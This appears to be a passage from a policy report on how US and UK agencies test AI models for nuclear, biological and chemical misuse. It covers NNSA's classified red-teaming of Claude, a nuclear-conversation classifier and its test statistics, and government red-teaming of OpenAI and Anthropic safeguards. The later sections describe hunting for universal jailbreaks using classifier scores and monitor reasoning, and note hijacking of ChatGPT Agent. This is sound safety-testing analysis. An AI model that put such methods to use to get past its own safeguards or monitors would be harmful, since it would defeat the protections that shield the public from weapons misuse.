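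It is also uncertain whether the tests continue. In a post about research with a national laboratory, Anthropic wrote that it "has previously worked" with NNSA on nuclear evaluations and safeguards. This wording may mean the tests have ended, or the company may only have been listing earlier projects. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still left nuclear evaluation to its government partner.

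### What developers publish about nuclear risk

The public has seen no scores, summary or verdict from the first tests. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

The 2025 system card for Opus 4.5 is more than 150 pages long, and its section on nuclear and radiological risks is one paragraph. Anthropic gives no test results in that paragraph, but states that the results help it and the government develop safeguards. The biology results take up about ten pages and include scores and thresholds. On one virology test, for example, Opus 4.5 scored about 48%, while human experts averaged 22%.

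Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed its "CBRN-4" threshold, at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Although this conclusion covers nuclear weapons, the reasons Anthropic gave were about biology. Readers cannot tell whether NNSA's results also supported the decision. Even for biology, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the people and programmes it was worried about, partly because it could not access relevant information.

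In the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. For nuclear risk, that comparison is reassuring only if someone has tested the stronger model and found it acceptable. The card's summary mentions only chemical and biological weapons among the types assessed.

OpenAI's system card for deep research gives readers more to examine, but its evidence is weaker because the company ran its own nuclear tests without classified information.

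### What an outsider can infer from the silence

NNSA would probably have withheld its results whatever it found. Attackers would learn from a bad result which model to use. Even a detailed good result could help them, because it would show which of the model's answers were wrong. The lack of published results is therefore not evidence that Claude is either dangerous or safe.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began work on the nuclear classifier, so the testers evidently thought that some conversations were worth watching for. They may have seen Claude give worrying answers, or they may have wanted a safeguard in place before a later model could give them.

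Anthropic's statements suggest that the early results were not alarming. In March 2025 it wrote that current models had not reached the point of substantially raising risks to national security. The company would have found it hard to write this if NNSA had just warned it of a serious nuclear danger, and it went on releasing stronger models. But the statement covered all types of risk together, relied on general feedback, and concerned models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic also called the partnership a success, which shows that the two sides managed to work together but not what nuclear weapons information Claude could provide.

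NNSA and Anthropic could publish more without revealing how a weapon works. They could state which models the agency tested, whether it removed the safeguards, how long the tests took, and whether the company had to change anything before release. Officials might object that even a pass or fail result would help an attacker choose between models. That is a fair reason to withhold the result for a particular model, but a much weaker reason to withhold the method. Biden had asked the department for a separate statement on whether its methods were adequate, and officials could probably release part of that statement.

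### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Nuclear laboratories also bring AI models into classified systems for their own work. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (30 January 2025), OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from the other two NNSA weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The planned uses included basic science, energy and nuclear security. For nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

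NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running the models on its own processors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. NNSA said that scientists would use the machine to study how plutonium ages, among other subjects, which the agency needs to understand because it looks after weapons that contain plutonium. It also listed work on "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", which could include testing AI safeguards, but it did not explain what the researchers would do.

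Under OpenAI's arrangement, a few of its employees have security clearances and help decide how a nuclear laboratory uses the model. Anthropic has not said that any of its employees do the same. The OpenAI employees may learn what the laboratory's scientists consider sensitive, but their announced task is to review uses of the model, not to measure whether it could help someone build a bomb.

OpenAI hoped the agreement would lead to joint safety work on nuclear and other weapons risks. But when it published the system card for its deep research model in February 2025, weeks after announcing the agreement, it had tested the model without any nuclear secrets.

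### The Genesis Mission and the Restricted Data cloud

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Through it, the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories are working with universities and companies to speed up science with AI. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

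The published commitments are mostly civilian. Anthropic agreed to work on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. It listed the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore as past projects with the department. In July 2026 OpenAI offered $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, to about 2,000 researchers. It also promised trusted laboratory leaders early access to some models so that they could prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". OpenAI offered this early access to help the laboratories use the models effectively, though officials could also use it to look for dangers before release.

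NNSA runs a classified part of the Genesis Mission. Its head, Brandon Williams, described his job as "to run the dark side of that", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In early 2026, the agency's Weapons Activities Office paid for a $10 million pilot with AWS, part of a $30 million contract due to last until 2027. An NNSA spokesperson said in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* that the pilot was meant to test core AI concepts quickly "within a secure, classified cloud environment".

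The Secret/Restricted Data cloud, which NNSA announced on 30 June 2026, is also a joint project with AWS. It connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites so that the people who design weapons and those who make them can use the same tools. NNSA listed product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses, and will run its first Genesis Mission work there. NNSA did not mention testing commercial AI models for risk.

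Williams argued that the agency has to buy from industry because companies now spend far more on AI than the government does. He said that a procurement cycle of five to seven years would be too slow and that "the U.S. government can no longer set the pace". A test programme also has difficulty keeping up with companies. NNSA, for example, had eight months to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Known approval | Announced purpose | Announced tests of AI risk |
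|---|---|---|---|
| Environment holding Claude, from 2024 | Top Secret | Nuclear risk testing | Nuclear and radiological |
| Venado with OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Classified, level not given | National security science, including plutonium ageing | Possibly biological |
| AWS pilot for the Genesis Mission, 2026 | Classified, level not given | Trying out AI for NNSA | None |
| NNSA cloud with AWS, 2026 | Secret/Restricted Data | Weapons engineering, simulation and data analysis | None |

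### Using one system for weapons work and risk testing

NNSA could use the new cloud both to study plutonium with AI and to test AI models for proliferation risk. Both uses require a copy of the model, people with the right clearances, and somewhere to store answers that may contain Restricted Data. If AWS can move commercial models into the cloud quickly, NNSA would have much of what Biden asked for in 2024. It would still need separate Top Secret systems for the most sensitive intelligence.

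Testers would need a separate copy of the model that has never had access to secret data. A weapons laboratory may want to fine-tune a model on its secret records or connect it to a classified library. If an official then asked that copy about weapon design, a correct answer might come from the laboratory's files, so it would not show whether the public version could give the same answer. The testers would also need to erase any data left from one test before starting the next.

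Everyday use by weapons scientists is also a poor substitute for a test. A physicist who works with a model for months will notice when it knows something surprising. But because she is an expert and asks expert questions, she learns little about how much the model would help someone with less training, which takes an uplift study to measure.

Sharing the infrastructure could also create a conflict of interest. NNSA wants the best commercial models for its own work, and developers want its business. An official who reports that a model is dangerous may delay or complicate a product that colleagues are waiting for. NNSA could reduce this pressure by having the testers report to someone other than the people who buy the models. The Claude tests involved NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office, whose head spoke for the agency when the tests became public. A different office,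 which handles weapons, paid for the Genesis pilot.

The new cloud does little to help a developer learn from a test. If NNSA tests a model there and finds that its answers reveal too much about nuclear weapons, the transcript stays in the classified system. NNSA then has to write a separate report for the developer's uncleared engineers that leaves out classified information but still shows them what to fix.

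## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that distinguishes conversations about making nuclear weapons from harmless ones on nuclear subjects. The company built it with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, after the agency's staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a classified system. The red-teaming had given Anthropic only general feedback, but the agency also supplied its list of risk indicators for the classifier.

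### How the two sides built it

NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write the list, which is meant to distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic did not say at what classification level NNSA shared the list. It may be unclassified but not public, or Anthropic may have needed employees with clearances to handle it.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then built the classifier to run in real time. A developer can build such a classifier by giving a language model the list as instructions, or by training a smaller model on labelled examples. Anthropic did not describe its technique, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts.

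The two sides needed test conversations whose correct labels they already knew. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of others, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. Officials checked the scores against the expected labels, Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle. Anthropic wrote that bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than the engineering.

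This method avoids the worst legal problem in testing a model's nuclear knowledge, which is that the answer key may be Restricted Data. A prompt for testing a classifier needs only a label, and an official can label a question as concerning without revealing whether Claude would answer it correctly. It is unclear whether the test material also included Claude's replies, because the text of Anthropic's description refers to prompts but a caption refers to "synthetic exchanges". If it did, someone had to make sure that none of the replies contained accurate secret information.

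### What NNSA could put in the list

An official can name a subject as a warning sign without disclosing any secret about it. The Energy Department already publishes a list of subjects that may signal Restricted Data. In a private list, NNSA could be more specific, for instance by naming combinations of subjects that would be odd for a student or a reactor engineer to ask about.

A classifier built this way can identify the subject of a conversation but cannot check whether Claude's answer is correct, because that would require the facts that NNSA withheld. It will flag an answer on a listed subject even if the answer is worthless, and it may miss a dangerous answer if the agency left the subject off its list.

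NNSA has the most reason to leave the most sensitive subjects off the list. Suppose weapons scientists know that the answer to an ordinary-looking industrial question solves a difficult step in building a weapon. The question's importance is then itself secret. Listing the question would show every reader that it matters, but if NNSA left it off, the classifier would treat it as ordinary engineering.

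NNSA could write a broader entry that covers the sensitive question along with many innocent ones. Readers would not know which question mattered, but the classifier would flag more engineers doing their jobs. Anthropic would see these false alarms but would not know whether a broad entry hid something important or was just badly written.

A general list can still be useful, because someone trying to build a weapon would probably ask about many subjects over several conversations, and the classifier needs to recognise only one of them. In Anthropic's test it missed about 5% of concerning prompts. If misses were independent, it would miss three such conversations in a row only about once in 7,000 attempts. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because a person whose questions fall outside the list once will often stay outside it. The classifier probably works better against a beginner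 who asks about the obvious subjects than against an expert who needs help with one obscure step.

### The test results

Anthropic reported that, in testing it called preliminary, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, and every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. Axios at first reported the errors as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, but later corrected its story.

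Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind in its text or in the caption to its results. FedScoop reported a total of more than 300. It is possible to estimate the mix from the percentages. Since all the errors were missed concerning prompts, the overall error rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the concerning share of the test set:

3.8% = 5.2% × concerning share

The share of prompts that were concerning is therefore 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%. Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share could be from about 71% to 75%. A set of 300 prompts would have contained about 219 concerning and 81 benign ones. The number of missed prompts must also be whole. In the smallest set of more than 300 prompts that fits all the percentages, the classifier would have missed 12 of 312.

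Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 81 trials, that limit is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 81.

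The test gives a better estimate of the detection rate because it had a larger number of concerning prompts. With about 12 misses in 230, the true rate for prompts of this kind probably lies between 91% and 97%. These ranges account only for chance. A bigger uncertainty is whether real conversations resemble the test prompts, as the ranges assume.

The 96.2% accuracy figure, which Anthropic put first in its announcement, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of concerning and harmless prompts. A classifier that labelled everything as concerning would have been about 73% accurate on this test. If only one real conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

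### How many flags would be correct

Suppose, for illustration, that a company handles a million conversations and 100 of them are concerning. A classifier with the detection rate from Anthropic's test would catch about 95 of those. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The last column shows how many benign prompts, by the rule of thumb, a classifier would have to label without error before its builders could claim a rate that low.

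| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct | Benign test prompts needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% | 81 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

The first row probably makes Anthropic's classifier look worse than it is. Most Claude users ask about subjects like cooking or spreadsheets, which are unlikely to set off a nuclear classifier. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, and therefore harder to label than the average conversation. If one conversation in 500 touches on a nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.7% of the harmless ones among these but makes no mistakes on other conversations, it would flag only about 70 harmless conversations in a million, and more than half of its flags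 would be correct.

That result depends heavily on how common concerning conversations are. If they made up one conversation in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, only about 11% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Anthropic has described nuclear conversations as rare but gave no rate in its announcement. It also did not report how many conversations the classifier had flagged, or what share of those were concerning. The company could publish these figures without revealing anything from NNSA's list.

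### False alarms about Middle East news

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. Anthropic did not disclose that percentage, which matters because it limits how many concerning conversations the classifier can catch. If the classifier ran on a tenth of the traffic, for example, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the concerning conversations, however well it did in tests.

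The classifier had no false positives in testing, and Anthropic took this to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations after news from the Middle East led many people to talk to Claude about nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not name the events, but Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites two months before the announcement. The test set may have had few prompts about current events, or those prompts may have been tidier than what people actually wrote.

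Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, a second step that summarises single conversations and then groups of them, so that many flagged conversations can be reviewed together. A conversation about enriched uranium and air strikes may look suspicious by itself, but it is plainly about the news when a reviewer sees it beside many others from the same week that mention the same places and politicians. According to Anthropic, the second step correctly identified the flagged conversations as harmless.

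The earlier example had about 95 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. If the second step dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 90 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 9% to 64%, but the system would miss about five more of the conversations it should catch. Anthropic has not published the corresponding figures for its own system, so the example shows only why a company would want the extra step.

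When conversations are reviewed together during a surge of interest in nuclear news, one serious attempt might be grouped with hundreds of harmless conversations and lost in the summary. But a reviewer who sees several conversations at once may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them.

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches real misuse comes from its own staff. Some of its red-teamers were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. This test was fairer than the synthetic one in one respect, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were professionals trying to write concerning prompts, and Anthropic did not report how many they sent or how many the classifier missed. It also described no case in which the classifier caught an outsider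 trying to build a weapon.

Finding the classifier's misses in ordinary traffic would take a lot of work. In the example of one concerning conversation in 10,000, a classifier that missed 5.2% of them would let through about one concerning conversation in every 190,000 conversations. Staff would have to read about that many to find one miss, and might not recognise it. A company can get a better estimate of the miss rate by regularly inserting test conversations into live traffic, much as the red-teamers did by accident.

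### A test that the builders wrote themselves

Anthropic and NNSA created both the classifier and its test, using indicators NNSA supplied for the classifier and examples it supplied for the test prompts. If NNSA left a subject out of both, the classifier could miss every dangerous conversation about it and still get a perfect score. The 94.8% detection rate therefore measures how well the classifier learned to recognise what NNSA had described, rather than what share of all dangerous nuclear conversations it would catch.

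Repeated testing and revision may also have raised the score. Each time Anthropic corrected the classifier's errors, it improved the result on prompts like the ones it had just used. Researchers normally guard against this by holding back a separate set of prompts for the final test. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it had done so, or which round produced the published figures. If Axios is right that the company also trained the classifier on synthetic prompts, it matters even more whether the final test used new ones.

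NNSA could run a stronger test by moving the classifier into a classified system. Weapons scientists who had not worked on the list could write test conversations there using everything they know, including the subjects the agency had withheld. They would tell Anthropic only the detection rate. If the rate were close to 94.8%, the shareable list would have captured most of what matters. A much lower rate would mean secrecy had left a serious gap, though NNSA might not be able to explain the gap to the company. Anthropic did not describe such a test in its announcement.

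Testing for false alarms mainly requires more ordinary conversations. Nuclear engineers, doctors, historians and students could write thousands of harmless prompts without access to any secrets, and outside researchers could collect them. Anthropic would only have to run the classifier on the prompts and publish the result. It might prefer not to let outsiders run the classifier themselves, because anyone who can query it freely can gradually work out which prompts it flags and so learn something about NNSA's list.

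### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

A good classifier would be of little use if AI models could not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. Heidy Khlaaf questions whether they can, since Claude has no nuclear secrets to give away if it never had access to any. Anthropic's case for the classifier does not depend on Claude already knowing such secrets. The company argued in its announcement that models are becoming more capable, so developers need to keep checking whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge, and that developers can take useful steps now. On this view, a company should have the classifier in place as a precaution before a model becomes dangerous. That is reasonable, but it does not indicate how large the danger is.

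Industry research supports some of the scepticism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises workshops that the Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there considered nuclear material the main bottleneck for someone who wants a weapon, ahead of knowledge. They also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful on its own, unlike in biology or chemistry. The Forum concluded that focusing on the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites may make more sense than focusing on the capabilities of AI models.

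Secrecy held back the workshop participants, as it had the companies. They could make little progress on weapons design without classified information, so they turned to two earlier dangers, the theft of material from civilian sites and the sabotage of those sites. Setting weapons design aside at the start probably affected the result, since the participants could learn little about how much AI could help someone design a weapon.

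The argument about material is also stronger for terrorist groups than for some governments. A terrorist group would find it extremely hard to get enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so information from a chatbot would rarely decide whether it succeeded. A government that already enriches uranium can get material more easily and may gain more from technical advice. Judge Warren had a similar worry about medium-sized countries in the *Progressive* case. But such a government would be foolish to ask an American company that monitors conversations for nuclear content, when it could run a downloaded model on its own computers. The classifier is therefore better suited to catching careless or inexperienced users than the governments that could gain most from technical advice.

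If the Forum is right about theft and sabotage, a list of signs of weapons development covers only part of the nuclear risk. The experts worried that a model could assemble scattered public facts about a nuclear site, help plan an attack on it, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. The Forum noted that people could misuse the same abilities against other infrastructure. A classifier that looks for nuclear physics might therefore miss them.

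### Wrong answers and access to sensitive data

Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) raises two further concerns about using AI for civilian reactors that also bear on the classifier. Companies want to use AI to draft the safety documents a reactor needs for its licence. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that generative AI would probably introduce mistakes into these documents, and that even a very small one could be catastrophic.

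The same unreliability should make a model less useful to someone designing a weapon. A beginner who follows a confident but wrong answer may waste months, and if Claude often makes such mistakes, many of the conversations the classifier flags will have helped nobody. Flagging them can still be worthwhile, because Anthropic learns that someone is asking. But wrong answers protect less against experts, who can recognise the mistakes and use the rest.

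The other concern is access to data. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk, because commercial language models are poorly secured and weak access controls could help a state or group that lacks the know-how to build a weapon. They describe how Westinghouse, a reactor maker, trained a model on its own nuclear data, and how Lloyd's Register is working with Microsoft to apply OpenAI's models to licensing records.

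These examples complicate Khlaaf's argument that models have no secrets to reveal. The public version of Claude may never have been trained on restricted records, but developers are training other models on information that is not on the open internet. This does not refute her argument, because reactor documents are not weapon designs. Still, a developer cannot assume that what is true of a general chatbot is also true of a model built for the nuclear industry. A company that sells such a model may need its own safeguard, because its users' ordinary discussions of nuclear technology could constantly set off a general classifier.

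The classifier required much less access than the projects Guerra and Khlaaf criticise. NNSA gave Anthropic a list it had prepared for sharing and kept the underlying secrets. A thief would still want the list, because it shows what the agency watches for. Anthropic's collection of flagged conversations may be even more sensitive, because it contains the questions that most resemble weapons work, along with Claude's replies. Some of those replies could contain Restricted Data without the company's staff knowing.

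### Sharing the classifier with other developers

Anthropic hoped that others would copy the arrangement, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is unclear what those companies would receive. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, but also wrote that it was making "these resources" available.

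A developer that received only a description of the method would still need NNSA to provide the risk indicators and check the labels. It could start much sooner if it received the indicators, the test prompts or the finished classifier. But these all contain or reflect information that NNSA chose to give to one company, so Anthropic would presumably need the agency's permission to share them. NNSA would then have to trust every company that received them. Sharing widely would protect more AI models, but it would also make the list of indicators more likely to leak, and a leaked list would help people avoid detection on all of those models.

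The Frontier Model Forum already had a channel for such exchanges. In March 2025, five months before Anthropic announced the classifier, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists nuclear capabilities among its examples of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore did not have to negotiate a new arrangement with its competitors.

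The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. These joint resources covered cyber and biological risks, but the update did not mention a nuclear equivalent or name any company that had adopted Anthropic's classifier.

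Nuclear work may simply be less visible. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate group on the subject, and the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that the group will release material only after expert review, because publications on nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. A company that had adopted the classifier might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it watches for misuse. The lack of a public announcement is therefore weak evidence that nobody has adopted it.

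In its January 2026 research update, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account, but it did not recommend that all developers use one. It wrote that there was still substantial uncertainty about which measures companies needed and whether AI developers or the nuclear industry should implement them. For future work, it proposed tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and discussions in which nuclear experts describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details. Developers could take part without partnering with NNSA, but the tests would have the same limitation as OpenAI's tests without classified information.

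Smaller developers are in a harder position because the sharing agreement covers only members of the Frontier Model Forum, and NNSA may not have the staff to repeat a year of red-teaming for each new company. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. A finished classifier would be especially useful to a small company, which is less likely to have its own safeguards team or regular contact with weapons scientists.

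### Open-weight models

A classifier of this kind works only if a company can see the conversations. Anthropic can check them because it runs Claude on computers it controls or through cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model can't see conversations when people run the model on their own computers. The developer could include a classifier in the download, but users could remove it. Publishing the classifier would also let anyone test which conversations trigger it and so learn about NNSA's indicators.

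Companies that host open-weight models online can still monitor their customers, and could in principle use the same classifier as Anthropic. This would catch people who choose the service for convenience, but anyone who expected to be caught could download the model instead.

A developer of open-weight models can act earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the possible safeguards but calls its effectiveness an open research question. A developer could run a classifier that uses NNSA's indicators over its training documents and leave out the ones it flags. False alarms would be much less harmful than in live monitoring, because each one removes only a little knowledge from the model and nobody has to investigate a user. Thousands of such errors could still make the model worse at legitimate nuclear engineering.

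Filtering training data has the same gap as monitoring, since a classifier will miss whatever NNSA could not put on its list. A capable model might also work out some of the removed information from the physics that remains, much as John Aristotle Phillips did from public sources in 1976. Anthropic could add new warning signs from NNSA to the classifier that monitors Claude, but after a model is released, its developer cannot correct either problem in the copies people already have.

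## Government testing of safeguards against biological and chemical misuse

Officials and developers can exchange test questions, model answers and detailed reports of faults without security clearances, because biological and chemical weapons have no equivalent of Restricted Data and most of the science is public.

Governments' secrets about biological and chemical weapons mainly concern people and programmes. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a pathogen or a nerve agent, how skilled they are and where they have got stuck. Some governments also keep records of their former weapons programmes, including practical lessons that were never published in journals.

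Officials need classified intelligence more to judge how much a model's answer matters than to check whether it is correct. An experienced biologist can confirm that a model has explained a difficult laboratory step correctly, but perhaps only someone who has read the intelligence knows that a particular group has the right equipment and keeps failing at that step. An official can't tell the developer about the group, but she can ask the developer to test that step first or to block more questions about it. The developer has to trust that her reasons are sound, though it can run the test itself and read every answer.

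### The safeguard tests of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how government testers had attacked their safeguards. The testers came from CAISI, the US testing centre, and its British counterpart, UK AISI. Both companies took part voluntarily, under agreements that CAISI had renegotiated by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

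According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI started testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The testing continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user, and the August release of GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both organizations' work on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks.

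The testers were especially interested in universal jailbreaks, each of which can get a model to answer many different harmful requests. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so a universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a trick that works for one question.

| | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions | Prototypes of safeguards | Several early versions of the classifiers |
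| Models | Versions with some protections removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Documentation | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
| Inside view of the safeguards | Written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores |
| Contact | About weekly | Daily in critical phases |

A classifier score is a number that rates how suspicious a conversation is. Ordinary users never see it, though they may notice when the system blocks them. Testers who can see the scores find weak points much faster. The written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models also sped up this search by showing testers why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept interrupting the work.

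UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product and others by changing how it enforced its policies, and it trained some of its classifiers further. It also used the testers' findings to build custom versions for UK AISI to test next. Anthropic patched several weaknesses, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that single technique would not have stopped similar ones.

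UK AISI and CAISI gave companies far more detail than Anthropic received from NNSA, which gave it general feedback on nuclear risk. The two agencies could share everything they found because a jailbreak is a fault in the company's product, and describing it reveals no government secret. An engineer can use such a report to reproduce the fault, fix it and ask for another test the following week. Most of the confidential information in these exchanges belonged to the companies, which chose to share it.

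### How strong the safeguards became

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many warnings while developing one. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker's account before the attacker succeeded.

This is useful evidence, but OpenAI relayed it, and neither company published how often attacks worked before and after the changes. CAISI's parent agency, the standards institute NIST, confirmed that the work led to concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI did the same, adding that it does such work to help developers and to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks. The institutes could publish the hours of expert work needed to find a universal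 jailbreak in each version, which would let outsiders judge the progress without learning how the jailbreaks work.

OpenAI noted that UK AISI found some failures that attackers without its special access would have had much more trouble finding. The number of weaknesses found is therefore a poor measure of how easily an outsider could have got past the safeguards, though it is a better guide to how much work the company still had to do.

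The public evidence on biology is also narrower than the two announcements suggest. CAISI's work with OpenAI that July was about attackers taking control of ChatGPT Agent while it is working for someone else, not biological misuse. CAISI found two flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had also been evaluating the chemical and biological capabilities of the company's models for more than a year, but gave no results. Anthropic did not mention biological weapons in its account.

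UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. If a policy left out a dangerous subject, the safeguards could pass every test while the model still answered questions about it. The nuclear classifier has a similar gap, but in biology the testers can address it. UK AISI's team included biosecurity experts who had access to the policy. They could object to an omission they knew of from published science, but would have to be more careful if they knew of it only from intelligence.

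Government advice to Anthropic seems to have gone beyond finding faults. Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had tested its assumptions and identified where it might need more evidence for its threat models, which describe who might misuse a system and how. It gave no examples, so it is unclear whether any of this advice drew on classified knowledge.

### The 2024 plan for classified biological evaluations

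President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which ordered the classified nuclear tests, also contained a plan for biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) describes its two parts. In the open part, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025. The tests were to cover whether the models could speed up the development of biological weapons.

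The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had until 22 May 2025 to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, deciding how many the government needed and which should come first. By 21 July, the Department of Energy was to create a pilot programme with the experts and facilities to run the evaluations.

Homeland Security's task was to supply information on threats, advise whether a proposed evaluation was feasible and help interpret the results. If intelligence analysts know roughly what skills and equipment a particular group has, testers could check whether a model would get people like that past the point where they are stuck. This would be much more precise than testing whether it helps "a novice". But the scenario would be secret, so the developer would probably receive only a verdict, as it does from NNSA.

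The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for "offensive capability development". NNSA's nuclear evaluations don't raise this problem, because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons, but treaties forbid it to develop biological or chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work for protective purposes, but outsiders can't easily tell the purpose of work in a secret facility. If officials there asked an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and then tested the answer in a laboratory, a foreign government that heard about it might suspect a weapons programme and start or expand its own.

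Officials could reduce the suspicion by restricting the tests to written answers, but they would miss the practical difficulties that stop many people in a laboratory. They could use harmless organisms instead of dangerous ones, or invite allied governments to observe. They could also publish the rules for the tests while keeping the scenarios secret. The memorandum left these choices to the agencies writing the roadmap.

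It is unclear whether the classified evaluations took place. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of government testing after both deadlines had passed, and neither company described a classified biological test. The work on biological guardrails that NNSA planned for the Venado supercomputer may have included such evaluations. A classified evaluation could easily leave no public record, so the lack of a public description is weak evidence either way.

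Open testing leaves more public evidence than classified testing. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the findings and links to a longer technical report.

### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, released DualChem, a standard set of chemistry questions for comparing AI models. Scale built this benchmark with CAISSI (formerly CAISI) under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to begin with.

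This arrangement lets the government act on what it knows without disclosing it. Officials may have chosen chemistry because of intelligence, because developers had tested it less than biology, or because it was convenient, but Scale did not need to know the reason to write good questions.

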